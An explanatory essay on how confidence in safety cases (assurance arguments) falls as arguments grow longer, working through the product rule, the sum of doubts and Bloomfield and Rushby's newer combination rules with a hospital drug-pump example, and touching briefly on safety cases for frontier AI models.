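# How confidence erodes across long chains of reasoning in safety cases

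## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to be confident in one?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil and gas installations and military aircraft, and in the past few years researchers have begun to sketch them for the most capable AI models. A safety case is also called an assurance case, though that term also covers arguments about security and other critical properties. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), describes the argument as "a reasoned, auditable artifact" supporting a top-level claim.

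No safety case proves that a system is safe. Tests cover only some of the conditions a system will meet in use, experts overlook hazards, and any assumption may be wrong. Each doubt may be small, but a case can have hundreds of parts, and safety engineers disagree about how much confidence its conclusion deserves given all the doubts together.

### The parts of a case

The invented example below shows the parts of a safety case for a hospital pump that feeds a blood-pressure drug into a patient's vein. It has far too little detail to convince a regulator.

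- Top claim: the pump is acceptably safe for giving this drug on an intensive care ward.
  - Side-claim: an overdose and air in the line are the only ways in which the pump could seriously harm a patient.
  - Subclaim: the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose.
    - Evidence: in 500 hours of bench tests, the flow never rose more than 5% above the setting.
  - Subclaim: the pump will not let a dangerous amount of air into the line.
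    - Evidence: in 300 trials with injected bubbles, the air detector stopped the pump every time.

The developers begin with the top claim, which has to name a setting because a pump that is safe with nurses close by may not be safe in a patient's home. Nobody can test "acceptably safe" directly, so the developers split the claim by hazard into two subclaims that they can test. The split is valid only if the list of hazards is complete, and the side-claim states that it is. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for building and assessing cases, and explains side-claims using the same kind of split. In its example, the developers must have found all the hazards and considered them both singly and in combination. The evidence for this might be that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. *The Interpretation and Evaluation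 of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives an example from aviation. Engineers may argue that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two, but the argument works only if the aircraft has no other mode of operation.

In the pump case, the side-claim is false because a pump that stops unnoticed can also kill a patient who depends on the drug. The top claim would therefore lack support even if both sets of tests were flawless.

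The lowest statements in a case are its leaves. They rest either directly on evidence, like the two subclaims about the pump, or only on assumption, like the side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step above the leaves to be deductive, which means that if the subclaims and the side-claim are all true, the claim above them must be true. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim, they regard the step as either fallacious or missing a subclaim. In an earlier report, Rushby also accepted steps that justify a claim strongly without proving it. The stricter rule makes confidence easier to judge because it moves the doubt out of the reasoning and into the leaves, where an assessor can examine it.

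Evidence needs interpretation before it supports anything. Bloomfield and Rushby separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For the pump, the measured claim is that the flow stayed within 5% of its setting on a bench, and the useful claim is that patients on a ward will not get an overdose. They illustrate the gap with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where extra armour would best help its planes survive. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, saw that planes with heavy engine damage had not returned to be counted, and advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

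A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types, all of which could arise in the pump case. A ward log that records a double dose would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself. A badly calibrated flow meter on the test bench would be an undermining defeater, because it is a reason to distrust the evidence. Testing the pump with water when the real drug is thicker would be an undercutting defeater, because the results could be accurate and still be weak evidence of how the pump performs on the ward. Developers can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt if they judge that it does not matter.

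### Who writes safety cases, and why AI developers began to

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, assurance in industries such as energy and transport had mostly meant following set rules for product design. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against this approach, which was thought to give developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. British regulations of 1992 require safety cases for offshore installations, and the practice has since spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving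 cars. Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is limited and hard to gather, though most practitioners believe they work.

Safety cases are attractive for AI because they are flexible. Frontier models, which are general-purpose models at least as advanced as the best ones in use, have no settled design rules, and any rules written now would soon be out of date. A safety case lets the developer choose tests and safeguards that suit the model, as long as the developer can explain why they are enough. Buhl and colleagues also expect that writing the argument down will expose gaps that are hard to see from test results alone. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing risks from their models. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, but British law does not yet require them.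 According to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and the lack of safety evidence before release is one of ten critical gaps.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI researchers have borrowed enough of the original safety-case practice. An aero engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. The AI safety cases published so far mostly start from a finished model and argue that it does nothing dangerous in tests. This criticism also matters for confidence, because a case that draws on a system's whole history rests on more kinds of evidence.

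AI safety arguments fall into four main kinds:

- An inability argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question.
- A control argument accepts that the model could cause the harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it.
- A trustworthiness argument also accepts that the model has the capability, and relies on reasons to believe that it will not use it to do harm.
- A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good grounds to believe.

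In 2025, Barrett and colleagues thought an inability argument might be enough for the models of the time, but they expected developers to need the other kinds of argument as capabilities grew.

### Confidence in a claim, and the risk inside it

Confidence is an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true. It measures a person's degree of belief, so two competent assessors can read the same case and arrive at different figures. It must still obey the rules of probability. Doubt is one minus confidence, so an assessor with 95% confidence in a claim has 5% doubt. For experts who prefer words to numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "very confident" stands for 99%, "confident" for 90% and "neutral" for 50%. Many assessors avoid numbers and judge a case by searching for defeaters and seeing how well the developers can answer them.

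Putting a number on confidence can be confusing because a safety claim often already contains a probability. In the sketch of an AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model's risk is below this threshold. The figure of one in ten million describes the model and the world it operates in, while the 90% describes how strongly the assessor believes the argument. The remaining 10% is the chance that the claim is false, not the chance of a catastrophe. If the claim is false, the true risk could be anywhere from the threshold to far above it.

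Barrett and colleagues explain the difference between a claim and confidence in it with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine all day tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence in the forecast. The forecast can itself be a probability, such as "The chance of rain tomorrow is no more than 10%." The 10% describes the weather, and confidence in the forecast still depends on how often the forecaster has been right about such statements.

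Safety engineers can state a probability within a claim or assign one to the claim itself. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, and the developer has to justify it with evidence and reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective system fails on a single occasion when it is needed, is below one in a million. Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), gives an example with two figures in the claim, 95% confidence that a system's reliability is better than 99.9% ("three nines"). In an external assessment, an assessor estimates from outside the argument how likely its claim is to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend internal assessment when a decision depends on an explicit figure for the system, and external assessment for comparing arguments. An assessor can also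 combine the two, for example by having 90% confidence in the claim that the probability of failure on demand is below one in a million.

This lets developers choose between making a stronger claim and having more confidence in a weaker one. A claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all is very strong, and few assessors would have much confidence in it. A claim that the chance of damage above some stated sum is no more than a few per cent is weaker and easier to believe. The limit on risk and the level of confidence in it are of little use separately.

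In some industries, developers can take an indirect route by following a standard, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics or DO-178C for aircraft software. The standard sets out how much rigour each level of risk requires, and a developer who follows it can appeal to the probabilities it attaches to that level. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough.

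### Conditional probability and independence

Confidence in a whole safety case depends on how its parts relate to one another, and two ideas from probability theory describe this. The first is conditional probability, the probability that something is true given that something else is. Suppose the road is icy on 20 of 100 winter mornings, and a bus is late on 12 of the icy mornings and 8 of the other 80. The probability that the bus is late is 20% overall (20 of 100), but 60% given ice (12 of 20).

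Two claims are independent if learning whether one is true does not change the probability of the other. For example, the probability that a bus is late is 20% whether a coin tossed at the bus stop lands heads or tails. But learning that a second bus on the same road is late raises the probability that the road is icy, and therefore that the first bus is late too, even though neither bus delays the other.

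Parts of a safety case are often related, as the two buses are. If one careless laboratory ran both sets of tests on the pump, a mistake in the flow results is a reason to recheck the air detector. A subclaim and its side-claim are linked more subtly. The step above them needs both to be true, so it depends on confidence in the subclaim given the side-claim, which equals confidence in the subclaim alone only if the two are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assessors supply the conditional figure without noticing, because anyone who judges one part of a sound case assumes the rest is true. They accept that some readers will find this too bold. Rushby had earlier proposed an explicit rule that assessors should read each subclaim assuming that the ones before it in the same step are true. Assuming all the others, including later ones, would risk circular reasoning.

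Confidence in a claim given the evidence is a conditional probability, and it can be high even when the evidence has added little. An assessor who was 95% sure that the pump was accurate before the bench tests, and 96% sure afterwards, has learned very little from them. An assessor who moved from 50% to 90% has learned a good deal, despite ending up less confident than the first.

### How large real cases are

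The pump case has six nodes, counting each claim and each item of evidence as one. Published cases are far bigger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) tabulates six, which have an average of 370 nodes, including 144 claims, 110 items of evidence and 99 defeaters. The smallest has 261 nodes and the largest 503. A case for a medical ventilator has 285, and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, has 330. The sample is narrow because Diemert co-wrote the papers behind four of the six cases, and his employer, Critical Systems Labs, published the ventilator case. Other teams may well write shorter or longer ones.

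Diemert and Weber modeled a safety case of roughly average size as a tree ten layers deep, with one or two subclaims under each claim and about 130 leaves. An assessor who wants a probability for the top claim must first assign one to every leaf.

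## How fast does confidence fall as an argument grows?

After putting a probability on every leaf, an assessor combines them into one probability for the top claim. The simplest methods assume that the top claim needs every leaf to be true, so one false leaf breaks the argument. The statements a conclusion rests on are called its premises. The premises of a single step in a safety case are the subclaims and the side-claim, and the premises of the top claim are all the leaves.

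### The chain rule and the product rule

Take the two subclaims about the pump, one about overdoses and one about air in the line. A claim that the pump is safe in both respects needs both. Imagine 1,000 pumps, all with equally good test results. Suppose 900 of them are safe from overdose, and 855 of those 900 are safe from air as well. Both subclaims are then true of 855 pumps in 1,000, or 85.5%. Multiplication gives the same answer. Confidence in the overdose subclaim is 90% (900 out of 1,000), confidence in the air subclaim given the overdose subclaim is 95% (855 out of 900), and 90% of 95% is 85.5%:

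P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

To add a third premise, treat "A and B" as a single statement and multiply by the confidence in C given that both are true. Repeating this gives the chain rule for any number of premises:

P(all n premises) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier ones)

The chain rule is exact however the premises are related. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) use it to judge whether a scientific estimate of risk rests on a sound argument. They multiply the probability that the underlying theory is adequate, the probability that the model is adequate given that the theory is, and the probability that the calculations are correct given both. They then simplify the last term to the unconditional probability that the calculations are correct, which they treat as independent because arithmetic can be right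 or wrong whatever the theory. The model's probability stays conditional on the theory because a model is unlikely to be adequate if its theory is not.

If all the premises are independent, the conditions drop out of the chain rule, leaving the product rule, which multiplies the separate confidences. For n premises with the same confidence p, the product is pⁿ. The product rule is also exact if the assessor's figures are already conditional, as Bloomfield and Rushby believe they usually are.

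Multiplying the figures gives the wrong answer when the premises are related and the figures are not conditional. Suppose that 45 of the 100 pumps that can overdose a patient are safe from air. Together with the 855 pumps that are safe in both respects, that makes 900 of the 1,000 pumps safe from air, and an assessor judging each subclaim separately would give each 90%. The product is 81%, which is 4.5 points below the correct figure of 85.5%, because a pump that is safe in one respect is more likely to be safe in the other.

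### The sum of doubts and the weakest premise

An assessor who knows nothing about how the premises are related can still work out a floor. Of the 1,000 pumps, 100 are unsafe because of overdose and 100 because of air, so no more than 200 can be unsafe in total. At least 800 pumps, or 80%, must be safe in both respects. The true number of unsafe pumps is 145, because 55 have both faults and the total of 200 includes them twice. Adding up doubts can therefore overstate the doubt in a conclusion, but it cannot understate it:

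doubt in the conclusion ≤ doubt in A₁ + doubt in A₂ + … + doubt in Aₙ

Under the sum-of-doubts rule, confidence in an argument is at least 100% minus the total of the doubts about its parts. If that total reaches 100%, the floor is zero and the rule guarantees nothing. Mathematicians call this floor the Fréchet lower bound.

The probability that all the premises are true also has an upper limit, which is the probability of the least likely premise. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, demonstrates both limits with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7, because their lengths add up to 1.7, and by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If each match's length stands for the probability of a premise, the overlap is the probability that both premises are true.

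One weak premise can greatly reduce confidence in a conclusion, as well as limiting how high it can go. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a step with five subclaims and a side-claim. If all six have 95% confidence, the product rule gives 74% for the conclusion. If confidence in the side-claim drops to 80%, the result falls to 62%, and further work on the subclaims could never raise it above 80%.

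The sum of doubts is older than its use in safety cases and belongs to probability logic, the study of how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusions, which the philosopher Ernest Adams developed from the 1960s. One of its results is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first established this in 1966, but Edgington credits Adams with recognising why it matters.

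This holds only for valid arguments, as two examples from Edgington show. If you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Now suppose that the three are playing tennis, and you are 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat Sue. You can have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. Similarly, if the subclaims in a safety case only "strongly suggest" the claim above them, confidence in the subclaims sets no minimum for confidence in that claim.

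The true figure can be as low as the floor. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), state that this is always logically possible when the conclusion needs every premise. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, for example, the statement "this ticket will lose" has a probability of 99% for each ticket, yet the statements cannot all be true. Their doubts add up to 100%, so the sum of doubts correctly gives a floor of zero. The product rule gives 37%, which is much too high. The lottery is an extreme case because the failure of any one premise guarantees that all the others are true. Parts of a safety case are more likely to fail together, as the pumps did, which puts the true figure above the product.

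Both rules apply only to premises that the conclusion requires. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats requires every answer to be right. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are right is less than one in 20,000. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer because it holds even if 29 of the 629 answers are false. By their formula, the probability that this conclusion is false is at most 21% however the errors are related, and negligible if they are independent. A typical safety case can tolerate fewer false premises than this second conclusion, since most of its leaves support different subclaims and cannot replace one another.

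### How quickly the figures fall

In the section *Of Unphilosophical Probability* of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observed that long arguments are less convincing than short ones: "Every new probability diminishes the original conviction". He was partly describing psychology, since he thought a belief loses its liveliness as the mind passes along a chain of reasoning. He also saw an exception. We do not doubt that Julius Caesar existed, even though our knowledge of him has come down through countless copies of books. Hume attributed this to the links being all of one kind, so that "After we know one we know all of them". In terms of the chain rule, each link has a probability close to one given the links before it, so multiplying by that probability changes little.

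The table gives the probability that every premise holds in arguments whose premises all have the same confidence. The first figure in each cell comes from the product rule, and the figure in brackets is the floor from the sum of doubts.

| Number of premises | 95% each | 99% each | 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% (75%) | 95.1% (95%) | 99.5% (99.5%) |
| 10 | 60% (50%) | 90.4% (90%) | 99.0% (99%) |
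| 20 | 36% (0%) | 81.8% (80%) | 98.0% (98%) |
| 50 | 8% (0%) | 60.5% (50%) | 95.1% (95%) |
| 100 | 0.6% (0%) | 36.6% (0%) | 90.5% (90%) |

Under both rules, confidence depends mainly on the total doubt, which is the number of premises multiplied by the doubt in each. Ten premises with 1% doubt and 100 premises with 0.1% doubt both have a total doubt of 10% and give about 90% confidence. When the total is this small, the two rules nearly agree, so an assessor can use either. They diverge as the total grows, and at 100% the floor is zero but the product is still about 37%. Under the product rule, confidence halves after about 14 premises if each is held with 95% confidence, 69 at 99%, or 693 at 99.9%.

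Real cases are long enough for this to matter. The six that Diemert and Weber tabulated average 110 items of evidence. If each item supports one leaf, and every leaf has 99% confidence, the product rule gives 33%. Without some knowledge of how the leaves are related, an assessor can only place the probability that they all hold between zero and 99%. The lower limit is zero because the doubts add up to 110%. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, call an argument form "degraded" if adding premises widens the range of possible probabilities for its conclusion. With two premises at 99%, the range is 98% to 99%, and with ten it is 90% to 99%.

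The cases also differ greatly in length. At 99% confidence per item, the ventilator case, with 54 items of evidence, would get 58% overall, while the case with the most evidence, 165 items, would get 19%. These figures don't show which system is safer, because the calculation assumes the same confidence for every item.

For a 95% chance that all 110 leaves hold, an assessor needs about 99.95% confidence in each, whichever rule they use. That allows a doubt of roughly one in 2,200 per leaf. Even a 50% chance requires 99.4% confidence per leaf under the product rule. Ord and colleagues think it reasonable to assume a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation in a risk estimate. They base this loosely on hospital records, where about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong, reasoning that risk analysts are more careful than busy hospital staff but not thousands of times more careful.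 Many leaves in a safety case involve much harder judgements than simple arithmetic, such as whether a bench test represents use on a ward, so an assessor would need unusually good grounds to claim 99.95% confidence in every leaf.

### When the argument fails but the claim is true

A figure of 33% is the probability that every premise holds. It does not mean there is a 67% chance the system is unsafe, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. For example, if the flow meter on the test bench was badly calibrated, the evidence about the pump is worthless, but the pump may still be accurate.

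To find the probability that the claim is true, an assessor has to count both possibilities. If every premise of a valid argument holds, the claim is certainly true. If some premise is false, the claim still has some chance of being true:

P(claim) = P(argument holds) + P(argument fails) × P(claim given that the argument fails)

Ord and colleagues use a formula of the same form to show that doubt about an argument can far outweigh the very small risk calculated from it. In a safety case, the formula implies that confidence in the claim should be at least the probability that the argument holds.

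Suppose the assessor of the 110-leaf case is 90% confident that the system would be safe even if the argument failed. Total confidence is then 33% plus 90% of the remaining 67%, or about 93%. The second part, about 60 points, comes from the assessor's prior, meaning what the assessor believed on other grounds, such as the record of similar systems. If the assessor would have been 90% confident without any safety case, more than a hundred items of evidence have added only about three points.

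Total confidence depends heavily on the 90% figure for the chance that the claim is true even if the argument fails. If that chance is 50%, total confidence is 67%, and if it is 10%, total confidence is 40%. The right figure depends on what has gone wrong. If a flow meter was faulty, the pump may still be safe, but if the argument missed a hazard that can kill patients, the top claim is false. For a case with many leaves, the assessor would have to average over all the ways the argument might fail, and nobody can list them all.

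A regulator may also have no reason to share the developer's prior. A developer who reports 93% in this example is mostly asking the regulator to accept an opinion formed before the argument began. If the prior rests on good evidence, such as years of safe operation, the developer can include that evidence in the case for others to examine.

People have long made the mistake of overlooking the chance that a claim is true even if its support fails. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume considers someone who doubts the result of a calculation, then doubts their estimate of their own reliability, and so on without end. He concludes that each new doubt weakens the belief until none is left. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, trace the error to multiplying probabilities along the chain while leaving out what happens if a link is false. In their example,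 each statement has a 90% chance of being true if the next one is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Multiplying only the 90% figures would reduce confidence to 35% after ten links, and to zero for an endless chain. Once the 50% chance is included, each further link lowers confidence in the original statement by less than the one before. Confidence falls from 90% to 86%, then to 84%, and settles at five-sixths, or about 83%.

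That correction explains how a well-founded belief can survive a long chain of imperfect support, but it does not stop confidence from falling in a long safety case. The leaves of a safety case mostly support separate parts of the top claim, and a false leaf at the bottom of the tree can matter as much as one near the top.

Bloomfield and Rushby point to a similar gap in aviation. Modern aircraft have an excellent safety record, yet these rules would give low confidence in the arguments for their safety. One explanation they offer is that aircraft controls correct themselves many times a second and have backups, so a small fault often does no harm. The aircraft may therefore be safe to fly even if the argument that its software has no dangerous faults is wrong.

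The calculated figure is a floor only if the steps are valid and the assessor has counted everything the claim needs. If the pump's developers left out the side-claim about other hazards and multiplied only their confidence in the two sets of tests, they could report a figure well above the truth. Adding the missing side-claim would help, but they might have overlooked something else. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would require a further argument about the first.

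### Why a more thorough argument can score lower

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate how confidence falls as an argument gets deeper. In their example, each claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, and every leaf has 99% confidence. The product rule gives 96% confidence for one level, 85% for two, 52% for three and 7% for four. The sum of doubts gives a lower bound of zero by the fourth level. Depth matters only because it adds leaves. Four levels need 256 leaves, and a flat list of 256 leaves with the same confidence would give the same result.

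This penalizes detail. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in a leaf stating that the pump's flow will be accurate on the ward. A reviewer wants to know more, so the developers replace it with ten leaves about low batteries, cold rooms, thicker drugs and so on. The assessor examines them and is 99% confident in each. The product for this part of the argument falls from 99% to about 90%, although the pump is the same and the argument is now easier to check.

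The assessor's figures may be inconsistent. If the ten leaves are independent, someone with 1% doubt about all of them together can have only about 0.1% doubt about each. The original 99% may have been too high, and dividing the claim may have brought out doubts that its broad wording had hidden. In that case the lower figure is an improvement. Or the new figures may be too low, because people tend to choose familiar numbers and find it hard to tell 99% from 99.9%. An assessor who never goes above 80% for a single judgement cannot give an argument with ten independent steps more than 11%, however strong the evidence. The figures may also all be right if the leaves are closely related, so that one fault in the pump would make most of them false together. The assessor cannot tell from the arithmetic which explanation is correct and has to go back to the evidence.

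If a regulator set a pass mark for calculated confidence, developers would have a reason to write shorter, vaguer cases. Deleting the side-claim about the pump's hazards, for example, would raise the pump case's score, even though that side-claim is the false one. It is therefore hard to compare the scores of two cases with different amounts of detail.

Extra steps can still raise the calculated confidence if they replace a doubtful step with much firmer ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from DO-178C, the aircraft software standard. For less critical software, developers can argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. For more critical software, they must also write detailed low-level requirements, then argue from the code to the low-level requirements and from those to the high-level ones. This takes more evidence, but developers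 can check two small steps much more reliably than one large one. If confidence in the large step were 90% and confidence in each small step 98%, the product rule would give 96% for the longer argument. The longer argument would score worse if confidence in each small step were below about 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered the two rules as rough tools for finding the weak parts of a case and for weighing the cost of more evidence against the confidence it would bring. They warned that the totals probably underestimate confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) no longer recommends either rule for general use, because both give very low figures for large cases and take little account of how an argument's parts support its conclusion.

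## Must every step be multiplied?

Bloomfield and Rushby gave up the product rule and the sum of doubts as general tools partly because neither reflects why developers split a claim. Two subclaims may cover different circumstances, such as a pump running on mains power and on its battery. Or they may rest on two different checks of the same thing, and the second check should then raise confidence. The product rule lowers confidence in both cases.

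Their December 2025 report, revised in March 2026, keeps the older rules where they fit and adds several others. The assessor works up from the leaves and chooses a rule for each step based on how its subclaims support the claim above.

### Logic first, probability second

Bloomfield and Rushby put numbers on a case only after it has passed two qualitative checks. First, reviewers look for defeaters, and the developers deal with each one. Second, reviewers check that the argument is sound, meaning that every step is valid and the reviewers judge every subclaim and side-claim to be true. A subclaim that hardly anyone believes should fail this second check and never reach the calculation.

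The residual doubts that developers accept can still add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby limit their number as well as their size. Developers might reasonably accept ten warnings that a code-scanning tool cannot resolve, but perhaps not a hundred. The assessor can then leave the accepted doubts out of the calculation as negligible, or give each one a probability of having no effect.

Rushby (2017) had already proposed judging whether a case is sound separately from how strong it is. In his view, other methods for quantifying confidence treated a case as a collection of evidence and ignored its logic. Separating the two judgements also means that, although a claim always needs all its subclaims to be sound, the strength calculation doesn't have to follow the same rule. There, the assessor asks how much doubt about the claim the subclaims remove, and two subclaims may remove more than either would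 alone. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is far from standard probability logic, which would calculate the probability that all the subclaims are true.

### A space of concerns

The new rules come from picturing a rectangle that contains every scenario consistent with what the assessor already knows. The claim is true in some scenarios and false in others, and the assessor judges how probable each scenario is. Confidence in the claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is true. A concern is a scenario in which the claim is false, such as one where the pump's air detector misses very small bubbles.

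Support for a subclaim eliminates some of the concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby draw the eliminated concerns as a coloured region, whose area stands for the confidence that the subclaim provides. With two subclaims there are two regions, and together they cover:

combined confidence = confidence from A + confidence from B − overlap

The overlap has to be subtracted because the sum includes it twice. The result then depends on the size of the overlap, which the assessor has to judge from the content of the argument.

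Two more factors complete the calculation for a step. One is confidence in the side-claim. The other is a factor for the strength of the inference, which is 1 unless the assessor has doubts about the reasoning itself:

confidence in the claim = inference factor × combined confidence in the subclaims × confidence in the side-claim

In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, developers argue from test coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised, to the claim that the program contains no unreachable code. Unreachable code, such as a disabled debugging routine, should never run, and it is dangerous because a fault might set it running. The side-claim could be that the developers measured coverage on the program as it runs on the machine rather than on the source code. Multiplying 80% confidence in the subclaim by 90% in the side-claim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference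 gives 68.4% confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the subclaim and the side-claim to be independent in most steps, and want the assessor to estimate the conditional probability directly when they are not.

### Four ways to read a step

Suppose the tests did not achieve enough coverage, and the developers add static analysis, which examines a program without running it. An assessor has 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code on the strength of the tests, and 90% on the strength of the static analysis. If the two methods fail independently, static analysis eliminates 90% of the concerns that testing leaves. Doubt falls from 5% to a tenth of that, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the diversity case, and its rule is the product of doubts:

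doubt in the claim = doubt left by A × doubt left by B × …

The result depends heavily on independence when the confidences are low. Two subclaims that each provide 49% confidence combine to give 74% under this rule, but the true figure could be from 49%, if both eliminate the same concerns, to 98%, if they eliminate entirely different ones.

At the bottom of that range, one region lies inside the other, so confidence in the claim is the higher of the two figures, which would be 95% for testing and static analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby see little point in building an argument this way. But when nobody can justify independence, they take the higher figure as a cautious substitute for multiplying the doubts, because the combined region can never be smaller than the larger of its parts.

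Subclaims can also address separate parts of the space, so that their regions do not overlap at all. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the partitioned case and suggest it for arguments split by hazard, component or operating condition. Each partition gets a weight for its share of the total concern or risk, and the assessor judges each subclaim only within its own partition. Confidence in the claim is the weighted average:

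confidence in the claim = weight₁ × confidence₁ + weight₂ × confidence₂ + …

Their example has two hazards but three partitions: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else, including both together. The weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 54 + 28.5 + 8, or 90.5%. Confidence in the side-claim that the partitions do not overlap and leave nothing out is 99%, and multiplying by that gives 89.6%.

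In the cumulative case, each subclaim is conditional on the earlier ones being true. Suppose an assessor is 98% confident that the pump will detect air in the line, 97% confident that the motor will stop if it does, and 95% confident that the alarm will sound if both of those happen. By the chain rule, confidence in the whole sequence is exactly the product of these figures, about 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from Barrett and colleagues, who had argued in three such stages that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI model in time. The cumulative rule measures the area that all the regions share, whereas the other three rules measure the total area the regions cover.

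### One set of numbers, seven results

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the old and new rules to a single step with three subclaims, held with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the cumulative case, they assume confidence of 0.89 in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 in the third if the first two are true. The last column gives the conditions under which each calculation is correct.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | When it is correct |
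|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 | As a lower bound, if the claim needs all three, however they are related |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 | The claim needs all three, and they are independent |
| Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The claim needs all three, and each later figure assumes the earlier subclaims |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | Exactly one of three equally likely situations arises |
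| Partitioned, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.45 + 0.255 + 0.16 | 0.865 | Exactly one situation arises, with those probabilities |
| Contained | highest of the three | 0.9 | As a lower bound, if any one is enough, however they are related |
| Diverse | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 | Any one is enough, and they fail independently |

Doubt in the claim ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, although the three starting numbers stay the same. Their meaning does change, however. In the partitioned rows, 0.9 is the confidence that all is well in one situation, and it implies nothing about the other two. In the diverse row, 0.9 is the confidence in the whole claim based on one line of argument.

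An assessor can often find the right row by supposing that one subclaim is false and the others are true. If the claim would then have to be false too, it depends on every subclaim being true, so confidence in it cannot exceed 0.8, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. Four of the seven results are above that limit, so an assessor needs a positive reason to use any of those four rules.

In a deep argument, this choice greatly affects confidence in the top claim. In the earlier four-level example, with 99% confidence in every leaf, the product rule gave 7%. If the assessor instead reads every step as partitioned with equal weights, and multiplies by the side-claim each time, the result is 85%. If every step is diverse, it is 99%.

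### What happens when a side-claim is false

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in the side-claim, whichever rule they used for the subclaims. This makes good sense when the side-claim is that a list of hazards is complete, because a gap in the list leaves the parent claim without support.

The same multiplication gives an odd result in the diversity case, where the side-claim is that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough. With 90% confidence in that claim, Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the combined confidence from 99.5% to 89.5%, and comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and slightly lower than the 90% from static analysis alone. An assessor who followed this rule would become less confident after receiving a second favourable result.

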